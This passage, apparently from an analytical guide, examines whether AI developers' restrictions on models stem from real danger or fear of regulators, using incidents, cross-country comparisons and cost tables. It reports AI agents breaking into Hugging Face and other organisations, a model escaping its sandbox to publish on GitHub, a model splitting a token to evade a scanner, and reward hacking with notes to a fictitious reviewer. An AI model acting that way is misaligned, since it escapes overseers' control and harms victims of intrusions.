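An incident often reveals a danger and provokes a reaction at the same time, as in the Raine case. More exact dates can then help show which one prompted the restriction. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. The pause limited OpenAI's own work rather than its customers' access, but an analyst can study it in the same way. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

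| | Late May to June | 16 July | 19–21 July | 7–18 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI knew | One team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet | Nobody had connected the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI | Its agents had attacked both its own systems and Hugging Face | Astra might have reached the Critical level |
| What the public knew | Nothing about these agents | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | From 21 July, that OpenAI's models were responsible | From 7 August, the result for Astra; from 18 August, the training pause |
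| What officials did | Ordered controls on Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | No known order or request about the attack | No known order or request about the attack | Members of Congress promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill |
| What OpenAI restricted | Nothing in response to these signs | Nothing new | Stopped the test, shut down a service used for training, and paused some training | Limited work on Astra and kept its largest planned run on hold |

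OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. But Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

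The dates limit how far that remark applies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the container service that its training runs depended on on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It reached its conclusion about Astra 18 days later, so that conclusion cannot explain the shutdown. It explains only the extra limits in August, when computing capacity used for Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the conclusion while other models received more.

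The order of events over those few days in July suggests that OpenAI acted out of concern about danger. It began stopping the test after a security alert on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI therefore first acted before it knew that the public was already discussing its own agents. It may have been protecting its own network more than anybody else, since the agents had just gained control of one of its computing clusters. By the time it announced its role on 21 July, its managers could expect a strong reaction to anything they did or failed to do.

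The earlier dates are less favourable. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident because the agents had overloaded a software server. It removed some of the weaknesses, then resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled this incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If that is true, OpenAI failed to pass the warning on to them. If the leaders did know, they ignored a danger until it became public, which would suggest they cared mainly about the reaction.

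The "AI Kill Switch" bill can't have started the July pause. By 10 August, lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce it, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but OpenAI had restricted its training three weeks earlier. The prospect of such a bill could still have made OpenAI more reluctant to restart its largest run.

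#### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own past test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reading the records on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, when it saw signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It told the testing company Irregular and contacted the victims on 27 July, then made the incidents public on 30 July.

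Anthropic halted its tests a week before the public learned of its incidents. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic says it did not know about any of them until the review, so it had not waited for months the way OpenAI may have.

These dates make concern about harm a more likely reason for the halt, which came before the public knew of Anthropic's incidents. But the public was already alarmed about the same kind of accident at OpenAI, so Anthropic had reason to expect that journalists would soon ask whether its models had done anything similar. It was better for the company to be able to answer that it had already checked and stopped.

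Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, but didn't describe the pause until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A firm that paused training to impress critics would normally have announced it at once, so the delay is slight evidence against that motive.

### Restrictions before outsiders knew

A better comparison is a pause OpenAI made earlier in 2026, when the public had heard of no such accident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In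 another case, a scanner had blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. Outsiders had seen the GitHub post, and some had copied its method, but they could not have known that the model had escaped from its sandbox to publish it. No regulator, journalist or victim was pressing OpenAI. The pause is therefore fairly strong evidence that OpenAI will restrict a model because of what it has seen the model do, and it weakens the suspicion that the company acted in July only because of the publicity.

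Anthropic has described two similar decisions. In February 2026 it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a reviewer who did not exist and found ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. Nobody outside the company knew of either problem. But a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix its training.

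This kind of evidence is weaker because firms may expect such secrets to come out eventually. Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover. A manager who expects a leak, a lawsuit or a new reporting duty may restrict a model early so that the record looks good later. In the decision rule, secrecy reduces the probability that outsiders will notice a harm but doesn't eliminate it.

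How much this matters depends on who could have exposed the problem. When agents break into another company, that company may find out. Only Anthropic's staff could have noticed the false notes to a reviewer, so fear of exposure is a poor explanation for undoing the training. The undisclosed wiki incident also suggests that firms do not always act as if everything will become public.

All these accounts come from the companies, which choose what to reveal and when. On 20 July, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described its earlier pause but gave no exact date for it. Anthropic mentioned its February and April decisions in a post responding to its own incidents. Outsiders have no comparable list of times when either company saw a similar problem and carried on. Dated internal records, checked by an outside investigator, would be much better evidence.

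### What ended the restriction

How a restriction ended can show why the developer kept it in place. A restriction based on risk should end when safeguards or test results improve, and one based on expected regulatory reaction should end when the politics change. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after finding no strong evidence of misuse, whereas Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

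OpenAI ended its earlier pause after testing a new monitor that followed the model's whole sequence of actions and could interrupt it. The company replayed a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had misbehaved, and the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity and then restored limited access. No official or critic knew of the pause, so political approval cannot explain why it ended.

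The summer training pause is harder to judge. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much, so outsiders could not check whether it later met its own condition. It published its full report on the attack on 26 August and restarted its largest run two days later, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. If only fear of a reaction had been delaying the largest run, OpenAI would have had reason to wait until the attention faded, although it may also have hoped that the report would satisfy its critics.

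Anthropic resumed its work in stages. It restarted internal cyber evaluations once it had a classifier that could block escape attempts and had moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. Before resuming external evaluations, it asked its partners to follow new rules, such as cutting off internet access by default and confirming this before every test. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them. The order of these stages depended on Anthropic's repairs, whereas Mythos 5 had returned in stages according to a government list of customers.

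The end of a restriction is evidence only about the motive that lasted longest. A firm may restrict a model because it fears a hearing, then keep the restriction because it has discovered a danger. The analyst should therefore record separately why the restriction began and why it ended.

How the limits on minors end will also help to explain them. Meta tied teenagers' return to a new version of its characters with parental controls, so an analyst can compare when the controls were ready with when access returned. Character.AI set no end date for its ban. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over users' mental health crises and suicides, according to The American Bazaar. If Character.AI had readmitted minors soon afterwards, that would have suggested it mainly feared the lawsuits. If the ban outlasts the settlements, the reason could equally be concern about teenagers or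 the prospect of a law like the GUARD Act.

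## Step 4: compare the same product under different laws

Comparing places can sometimes separate the two motives when a danger and an outside reaction appear too close together for dates to do so. If a model is equally dangerous in two countries, but its developer restricts it only in the one with a relevant law, the law explains the difference. The analyst should leave out any restriction that a government ordered, such as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls.

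A regional difference also narrows the possible results of the counterfactual test. If a developer leaves its model unrestricted where no law applies, it evidently does not think the danger alone justifies the restriction. Its restriction in the country with the law must then be reaction-driven or need both motives, but the comparison does not show which. Suppose restricting a model costs each of two firms 100 per country. One firm values preventing the harm at 60 and avoiding the legal penalties at 50, while the other values them at zero and 120. Both restrict the model only where the law applies, the first for both reasons combined and the second because of the penalties alone.

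### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Economists have used this kind of comparison to study defensive medicine. A doctor who orders an extra scan may be worried about the patient or about being sued, and the scan is the same either way. But malpractice law differs between US states, while heart patients in different states need similar care.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared the trend in spending in states that had directly limited doctors' liability, for instance by capping damages, with the trend in other states. It found that direct limits reduced spending by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

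*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler 1999) reports that the savings were larger for patients with a less severe form of heart disease than for heart attack patients. This fits the theory, because doctors have more discretion in milder cases. The extra treatment that liability had induced cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

Later research cast doubt on these results. *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2017) studied nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. It found that the caps had no significant effect on Medicare's hospital spending and that Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. According to a Cato Institute summary, the researchers also reproduced the fall in spending after the 1980s caps, but it shrank to near zero when they controlled for more differences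 between states.

Spending may have risen because doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes avoid risky patients and procedures, and a cap on damages can lead them to take on more of both. An AI developer that withholds a product from a country with strict laws acts like a doctor who turns away a risky patient.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a closer comparison, which Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber made using the US military's health system. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their family members can sue in both places. The economists compared on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients, and used patients who could sue in both places to adjust for general differences between the two settings. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less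 care overall and 22% less diagnostic testing, and the economists found no evidence that their health suffered.

Fear of lawsuits therefore probably does change what some doctors do, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group.

### The difference-in-differences calculation

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose a chatbot refuses some questions about medicines. One country passes a law on medical advice from chatbots and another does not. The analyst asks the chatbot the same questions in both countries before and after the law.

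| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new law | 4% | 15% | 11 points |
| Country without it | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The estimated effect of the law is (15 − 4) − (8 − 5) = 8 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the first country would attribute all 11 points to the law.

The calculation assumes that refusals would have risen equally in both countries without the law. The analyst can check whether this is plausible by repeating the test several times beforehand. If refusals were already rising faster in the first country, the estimate is too high.

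The developer may have added the 3 points common to both countries because it found a danger, or because of bad publicity around the world. Comparing the countries shows how the law affects the difference between them, but not why the developer restricts the product worldwide.

### Meta's multimodal models in 2024

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model (one that can handle images, audio and video as well as text), but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

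Meta's statement did not name a law. Silicon Republic reported that Meta was concerned about how it could train models on Europeans' data, which points to the General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018. According to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear whether the obstacle was the AI Act (then about to enter into force), the Digital Markets Act or something else.

ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta planned to offer the same model in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection law. A multimodal model is hardly more dangerous in Paris than in London, so danger is a poor explanation for treating the two markets differently. The similar laws also suggest that Meta was worried about how EU regulators would apply data protection law, or about a different EU law.

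Meta still intended to release a text-only version of its largest Llama 3 model in the EU, according to The Decoder, so it was not avoiding the European market altogether. But this comparison is weak evidence of Meta's motive, because adding images and video to a model can increase both its dangers and its legal problems.

Two years later, in October 2026, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* listed Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots among the products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. If uncertainty about new rules had been Meta's only problem in 2024, such gaps should have become rarer as the rules became clearer. However, Muse is a different product and may face different legal obstacles.

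### Apple's Siri AI in 2026

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that requires the largest digital companies to open their products to rivals.

Apple said that EU regulators wanted it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had designed an intermediary program that would let rivals use the same features more safely. It proposed to introduce the program over 18 months while Siri AI was already available, but the European Commission refused.

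Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU" (Newsday, 2026). He said Apple had asked for an exemption, but the Commission could not grant it because that would have favoured Siri over rival assistants (Geo News, 2026).

Siri AI launched in September. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that the EU restrictions did not apply in the UK. Mac owners in the EU could use the assistant from the start, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, an article on a German site that covers Apple news.

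| | iPhone and iPad | Mac |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Withheld | Available |
| UK | Available | Available |

If Siri AI scores 1 where it is available and 0 where it is withheld, the gap between the EU and the UK is 0 − 1 = −1 on iPhones and 1 − 1 = 0 on Macs. The difference-in-differences is therefore −1 − 0 = −1. This method compares two kinds of device instead of two dates, much as Frakes and Gruber compared two kinds of patient. If European languages or a lack of local staff had kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU, the same problem would have affected Macs.

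The French case also counts against language as the reason. Siri AI supports French, but iPhone owners in France still could not use it in November, according to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests that Apple had not finished the product and blamed the EU. That might explain why German speakers had to wait for their language, but Apple considered the product good enough to release on British iPhones.

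The DMA therefore explains the gap, but Apple's motive is harder to establish. The danger Apple described would come from rival assistants, which it would have to admit only because of the law. A company in this situation would withhold Siri AI whether it sincerely feared for its users' data or wanted to keep rivals off its phones for commercial reasons.

Apple may also be using the delay to put pressure on the EU. SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?* reports that Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman believes Apple hopes frustrated customers will demand a change in the EU's approach. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to Euronext. A long delay would therefore be expensive for Apple, but it might also lead many customers to complain.

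In November Apple described its talks with the EU as constructive but still gave no launch date. The terms of an eventual launch would help show which explanation is right. If Apple launches Siri AI once its intermediary is ready, security was probably a real concern. If it launches without the intermediary as soon as the Commission drops its demands for rivals' access, Apple more likely delayed the launch to protect Siri or pressure regulators.

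### The limits on Grok's images

In January 2026, users of the social media platform X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or began inquiries, according to Channels TV (2026). On 14 January, X announced new limits in a statement, quoted by DW, that covered editing and generating images separately.

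- Editing: no user anywhere could have the Grok account alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
- Generating: X would block all users from creating new images of real people in such clothing, but only in jurisdictions where this was illegal.

These measures are easy to confuse. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the limit on editing as applying only where such images were illegal. An analyst who relied on it would record a regional difference in the editing limit that X had not announced.

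The difference in what users could generate in different places came from the law. X tied the block to local laws, which took effect at different times, and TechSpot (2026) names the UK as one place where it applied. A sexualised image harms the person it shows wherever the user is. By continuing to allow such images where they were legal, X showed that it did not consider this harm enough reason to block them.

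X limited editing worldwide, so there is no difference between countries to compare. It may have done so because of the harm, or because outsiders were threatening its business everywhere. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. That threat would have given X a reason to impose a worldwide limit even if only some countries had a relevant law. X announced the limit after the investigations and blocks had begun, which also suggests that it was responding to the regulatory reaction it expected, though the same scandal had revealed the harm.

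An announced limit may also differ from what users experience. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images with Grok the next day. TechSpot reported that an earlier limit had left editing open on X's desktop site and in the separate Grok app. The analyst should therefore run the same requests from each country, with both free and paid accounts, before calculating any difference.

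### Chinese companies and the July 2026 rules

On 10 April 2026 China's internet regulator and four other government departments issued rules for AI services that offer sustained, human-like emotional interaction. Their starting date is 15 July (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). The rules require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

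Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao let users create characters with their own personalities and chat with them. In early July both companies told users they would withdraw these features, as Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reported. Alibaba scheduled Qwen's humanlike characters to end on 10 July and its other custom agents to end on 15 July. ByteDance scheduled Doubao's whole feature to end on 15 July and gave users until 15 October to read their old chats, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*.

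Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba cited uncertainty about the new rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) adds that Alibaba was taking its feature offline only until it could work out how to comply.

The dates fit this explanation. Alibaba and ByteDance kept the characters running for about three months after the government issued the rules, then removed them just as the rules took effect. Fear that users would become emotionally dependent would not explain why they chose that week.

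ByteDance and Alibaba also removed more than the rules covered. The features they removed let users create tutors as well as companions, and Qwen closed its broader agent services too. The rules do not cover workplace and productivity agents, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). A company that is unsure what a regulator will allow may find it easier to remove a whole feature than to separate the permitted characters from the forbidden ones.

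There is no good foreign comparison for this case. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that US regulators had also identified the risk of emotional dependency but responded differently. The American company Character.AI banned open-ended chat only for minors, but it differs from Alibaba and ByteDance in its product and users as well as the law it faces. A better test would be whether any chatbot that ByteDance offers outside China kept its custom characters after 15 July.

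Compliance ahead of a deadline can also distort the "before" measurement. The Next Web reported that Tencent removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June. An analyst who compared the end of June with the end of July would find no change at Tencent and conclude that the rules had not affected it. The first measurement should come from before 10 April, or earlier if companies had already seen a draft.

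### What can mislead the comparison

The same model can do different amounts of harm in different countries. A model that writes much better English than Hungarian is more useful to a scammer in London than to one in Budapest. A developer may also lack staff who can review complaints in Hungarian. Either could lead the developer to restrict the model differently in the two countries for reasons unrelated to the law. Comparing Ireland with the UK removes much of this problem, since people in both countries speak English but only Ireland is in the EU.

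A developer may apply the strictest law everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. Suppose the developer in the invented example raises refusals by 11 points in both countries because of the new law. The calculation then gives 11 − 11 = 0, although the law caused the whole change. A worldwide restriction that begins on the day one country's law takes effect suggests that the developer has applied that law everywhere.

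When a developer withholds a product to put pressure on lawmakers, the difference in availability still depends on the law, but the law may not require it. Loudly blaming the law is weak evidence of this tactic, because a firm that really cannot comply also has to explain the delay to its customers. Stronger evidence is that the developer rejected a workable way to comply, or that a competitor launched a similar product under the same law.

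AI analysts also have far fewer places to compare than Kessler and McClellan had. The EU's member states share the DMA and the AI Act, so they count as roughly one case for those laws. With so few cases, analysts can mistake a dispute between one company and the Commission for a general effect of the law. Even the medical result, which drew on many US states, nearly disappeared when other economists added more controls.

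The medical researchers also checked whether patients fared worse where doctors faced less legal risk. An analyst studying AI restrictions can look for extra harm in countries where the developer left the same product unrestricted. If the analyst finds none after a year or two, the restriction elsewhere probably prevented little, though the developer may have expected it to prevent more.

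## Step 5: check what the restriction blocks, what it costs and who gains

When a developer restricts a model in the same way everywhere, the analyst cannot compare countries. The analyst can still examine which requests the restriction stops, what the developer loses by imposing it, and whether the developer gains from it in other ways.

A firm worried about appearances tends to block whatever outsiders would notice. A specialist can check for this with two sets of requests. The first asks in dull technical language for help with the steps that attackers find hard. The second uses alarming words to ask about something harmless, such as the plot of a film about a plague. If the model helps with the hard steps but refuses to discuss the film, the developer either built the block for appearances or built it badly.

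### False positives and missed cases

A safeguard classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a missed case when it lets a dangerous one through. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Each missed case causes an expected harm of 20,000, and each false positive causes the user a harm of 1. These numbers are invented.

| Classifier | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
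|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Crude, with a narrow block | 60 | 40 | 10,000 | 810,000 |
| Crude, with a broad block | 95 | 5 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Precise | 95 | 5 | 60,000 | 160,000 |

In this example, a developer that has only the crude classifier should choose the broad block if a missed case does more than about 11,100 times as much harm as a false positive, even though more than 99.9% of the requests it stops are harmless. Silly refusals are therefore weak evidence that a developer was insincere. A ratio that high is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude poem.

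An honest developer should narrow the block when it gets a better classifier. If the block stays broad after that, it probably has another purpose.

### What Claude Fable 5 blocked

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited four kinds of request and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. One of the four was distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Danger, the expected regulatory reaction and commercial interest could each explain some of these measures.

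| Measure | Danger | Expected reaction | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity block | Help for attackers | Blame for an attack | An earlier launch |
| Biology and chemistry block | Help with weapons | Blame for an attack | An earlier launch |
| Distillation block | Copies without safeguards | Anger over foreign copies | Protection from copying |
| Limits on AI development | Faster progress by careless developers | Little | Obstacles for rivals |
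| 30-day data retention | Attacks that show up only across many requests | Records to show investigators | Little, since it put customers off |

The cybersecurity block fits the danger well. Anthropic blocked writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. With the block on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's test attacks, though these tests did not include attempts to get around the block. Outsiders who tried to get around it in a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours found no jailbreak that worked on everything, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The classifiers also missed the technique that Amazon researchers discovered, which led the government to order the shutdown described under Step 1.

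The biology block was much cruder. One user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said he could not say "hello" to the model, and suspected that his earlier chats about biology were the reason. Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a low overall rate can still mean constant interruptions for some users. If biologists account for 3% of sessions and a classifier interrupts all of them, the overall rate is still only 3%.

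Anthropic did have evidence of danger. Its system card describes an exercise in which six teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in language models, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. According to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, two of the three teams without an expert on plant diseases did better than all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace scarce expertise, which is what Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is about. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, though less clearly than earlier models had.

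Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Concern about weapons therefore explains why Anthropic blocked biology requests, and it blocked so many because it wanted to release the model soon. Fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation, since refusing to discuss mitochondria was itself embarrassing, but fear of blame for an attack remains possible.

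On 7 August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 could then answer many more everyday health questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. This is what we would expect from a developer that blocked biology because of weapons risk and had only a crude classifier at first. However, Anthropic did not report in the announcement how often the classifier missed dangerous requests.

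The distillation block is harder to assess. Anthropic said it had caught large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities, and that the copies might lack safeguards. Futurism called the company's complaints about copying hypocritical, because Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's work. If the block also regularly stops universities in friendly countries from training small, harmless models on Fable 5's answers, protecting the product explains more of the restriction.

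### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic notified users when a classifier passed their cybersecurity or biology request to the older model Opus 4.8. At launch, it did not notify them when Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with developing the most advanced language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and giving the model a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

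*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, who usually sympathises with safety concerns, said that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that firms use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back medical research. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Wall Street Journal that the "uniform disdain" was almost unprecedented for a safeguard.

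Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the limits visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user. The company said it had hidden the limits because people can test a visible block until they find a way around it, so a visible block has to stop more harmless requests to be equally secure.

This is a real trade-off, but Anthropic had underestimated a drawback of the hidden version. A hidden block that affects 0.03% of requests affects 300 in a million. If a visible block stopped 3,000, it would interrupt ten times as many, but everybody else would know that their answers were genuine. With a hidden block, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. The blogger thezvi made this argument while defending most of Anthropic's other safeguards.

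The outcry changed how the limits worked but did not remove them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals. If Anthropic had cared mainly about its critics, it could have done so. It kept the limits, so danger or commercial interest must explain them.

Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was danger. It had written in a February risk report that it might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. According to thezvi, it also clarified that the main targets were foreign adversaries, who can ignore its terms of service.

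Several signs suggest a commercial interest. Anthropic's terms ban customers from developing competing models, however careful those customers are. The system card presents the limits partly as a way to enforce this ban and calls them "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. Anthropic had also concluded that the model was still much worse than its own engineers at AI research, which makes it less urgent to keep the model from outside engineers.

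Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic went on using its best model for its own AI research. Fortune (2026) quotes him proposing the reverse, that the leading lab should stop using its top model for AI research and let everyone else use it, so that the most advanced models would not improve further. This would work only until a rival caught up, unless the rival accepted the same rule. Anthropic chose a restriction that hurt its competitors, but Howard's plan shows that a developer worried about the pace of AI could choose one that hurts itself instead.

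Even thezvi, who considered the limits legitimate, thought Anthropic's motive might be partly competitive. Commercial interest probably influenced this measure more than it influenced the biology or cybersecurity blocks, although Anthropic may also have been worried about less careful rivals.

### The 30-day data retention rule

Anthropic required organisations that used Fable 5 to let it or their cloud provider keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. The rule overrode businesses' agreements that nobody would keep their data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

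The rule fits a specific danger. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks one request at a time may find nothing unusual, but a program that can compare the requests will detect the pattern. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data and to log each time an employee viewed it.

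The rule soon caused problems for customers. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms must often strictly limit who sees their data, and many regulated companies told Anthropic that the rule was difficult to accept.

Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a replacement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software checks for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, whose own staff review the case. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 without data retention until the system was ready.

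This change counts slightly against the original rule, because Anthropic gave these customers an interim period without the protection it had called necessary. Competition probably influenced the decision. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that a month earlier OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. But Anthropic did develop a new way to detect the same attacks and does not charge for it.

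The retention rule is still better evidence of concern about harm than most of Fable 5's restrictions, because it annoyed valuable customers, brought little favourable publicity and did nothing to hold back rivals. But Anthropic may also have wanted records to defend itself after an attack. It may not have foreseen how strongly customers would object, in which case their objections don't show what it was willing to give up.

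### When a cost is evidence of motive

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about a firm because other kinds of firms would find it too expensive to copy. A maker of reliable washing machines can cheaply offer a ten-year guarantee, but a maker of bad ones would spend too much on repairs, so the guarantee is evidence that the machine is reliable. Giving up revenue can similarly be evidence that a firm is concerned about harm, provided that an unconcerned firm would not give it up too.

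Suppose, again with invented figures, that restricting a model costs each of two firms 80 in lost sales. Only one cares about the harm, but both benefit from looking careful.

| | Firm that cares about harm | Firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value of preventing harm | 60 | 0 |
| Value of looking careful | 30 | 30 |
| Total benefit | 90 | 30 |
| Restricts at a cost of 80? | Yes | No |
| Restricts if other gains cut the cost to 25? | Yes | Yes |

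If restricting a model costs 80, only the firm that cares about harm does it, so outsiders can infer its motive. If the restriction also brings commercial gains worth 55, the net cost falls to 25 and both firms restrict. Outsiders then can't infer a firm's motive from the restriction, even though the lost sales are as large as before. In the decision rule, these gains reduce B, the profit the firm gives up.

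A restriction can bring commercial gains, which analysts should subtract from the lost revenue before they treat the loss as evidence. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, for example, could have brought several such gains.

Scarce computing capacity can make a restriction much less costly. Suppose a developer can run 100 units of work and earns 10 per unit from its old model or 13 from its new one. If customers of the old model already use all the capacity, the new model would bring in 1,300, but withholding it costs only 300 because the old model still earns 1,000. Anthropic was short of capacity by June, when it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and to extend this if capacity allowed. An analyst would need similar evidence from April to conclude that scarcity made it cheap to withhold Mythos Preview.

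A small group of customers may also pay higher prices. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview's partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output once their free credits ran out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Mythos Preview was two and a half times as expensive, but this proves little without figures for what each model cost to run.

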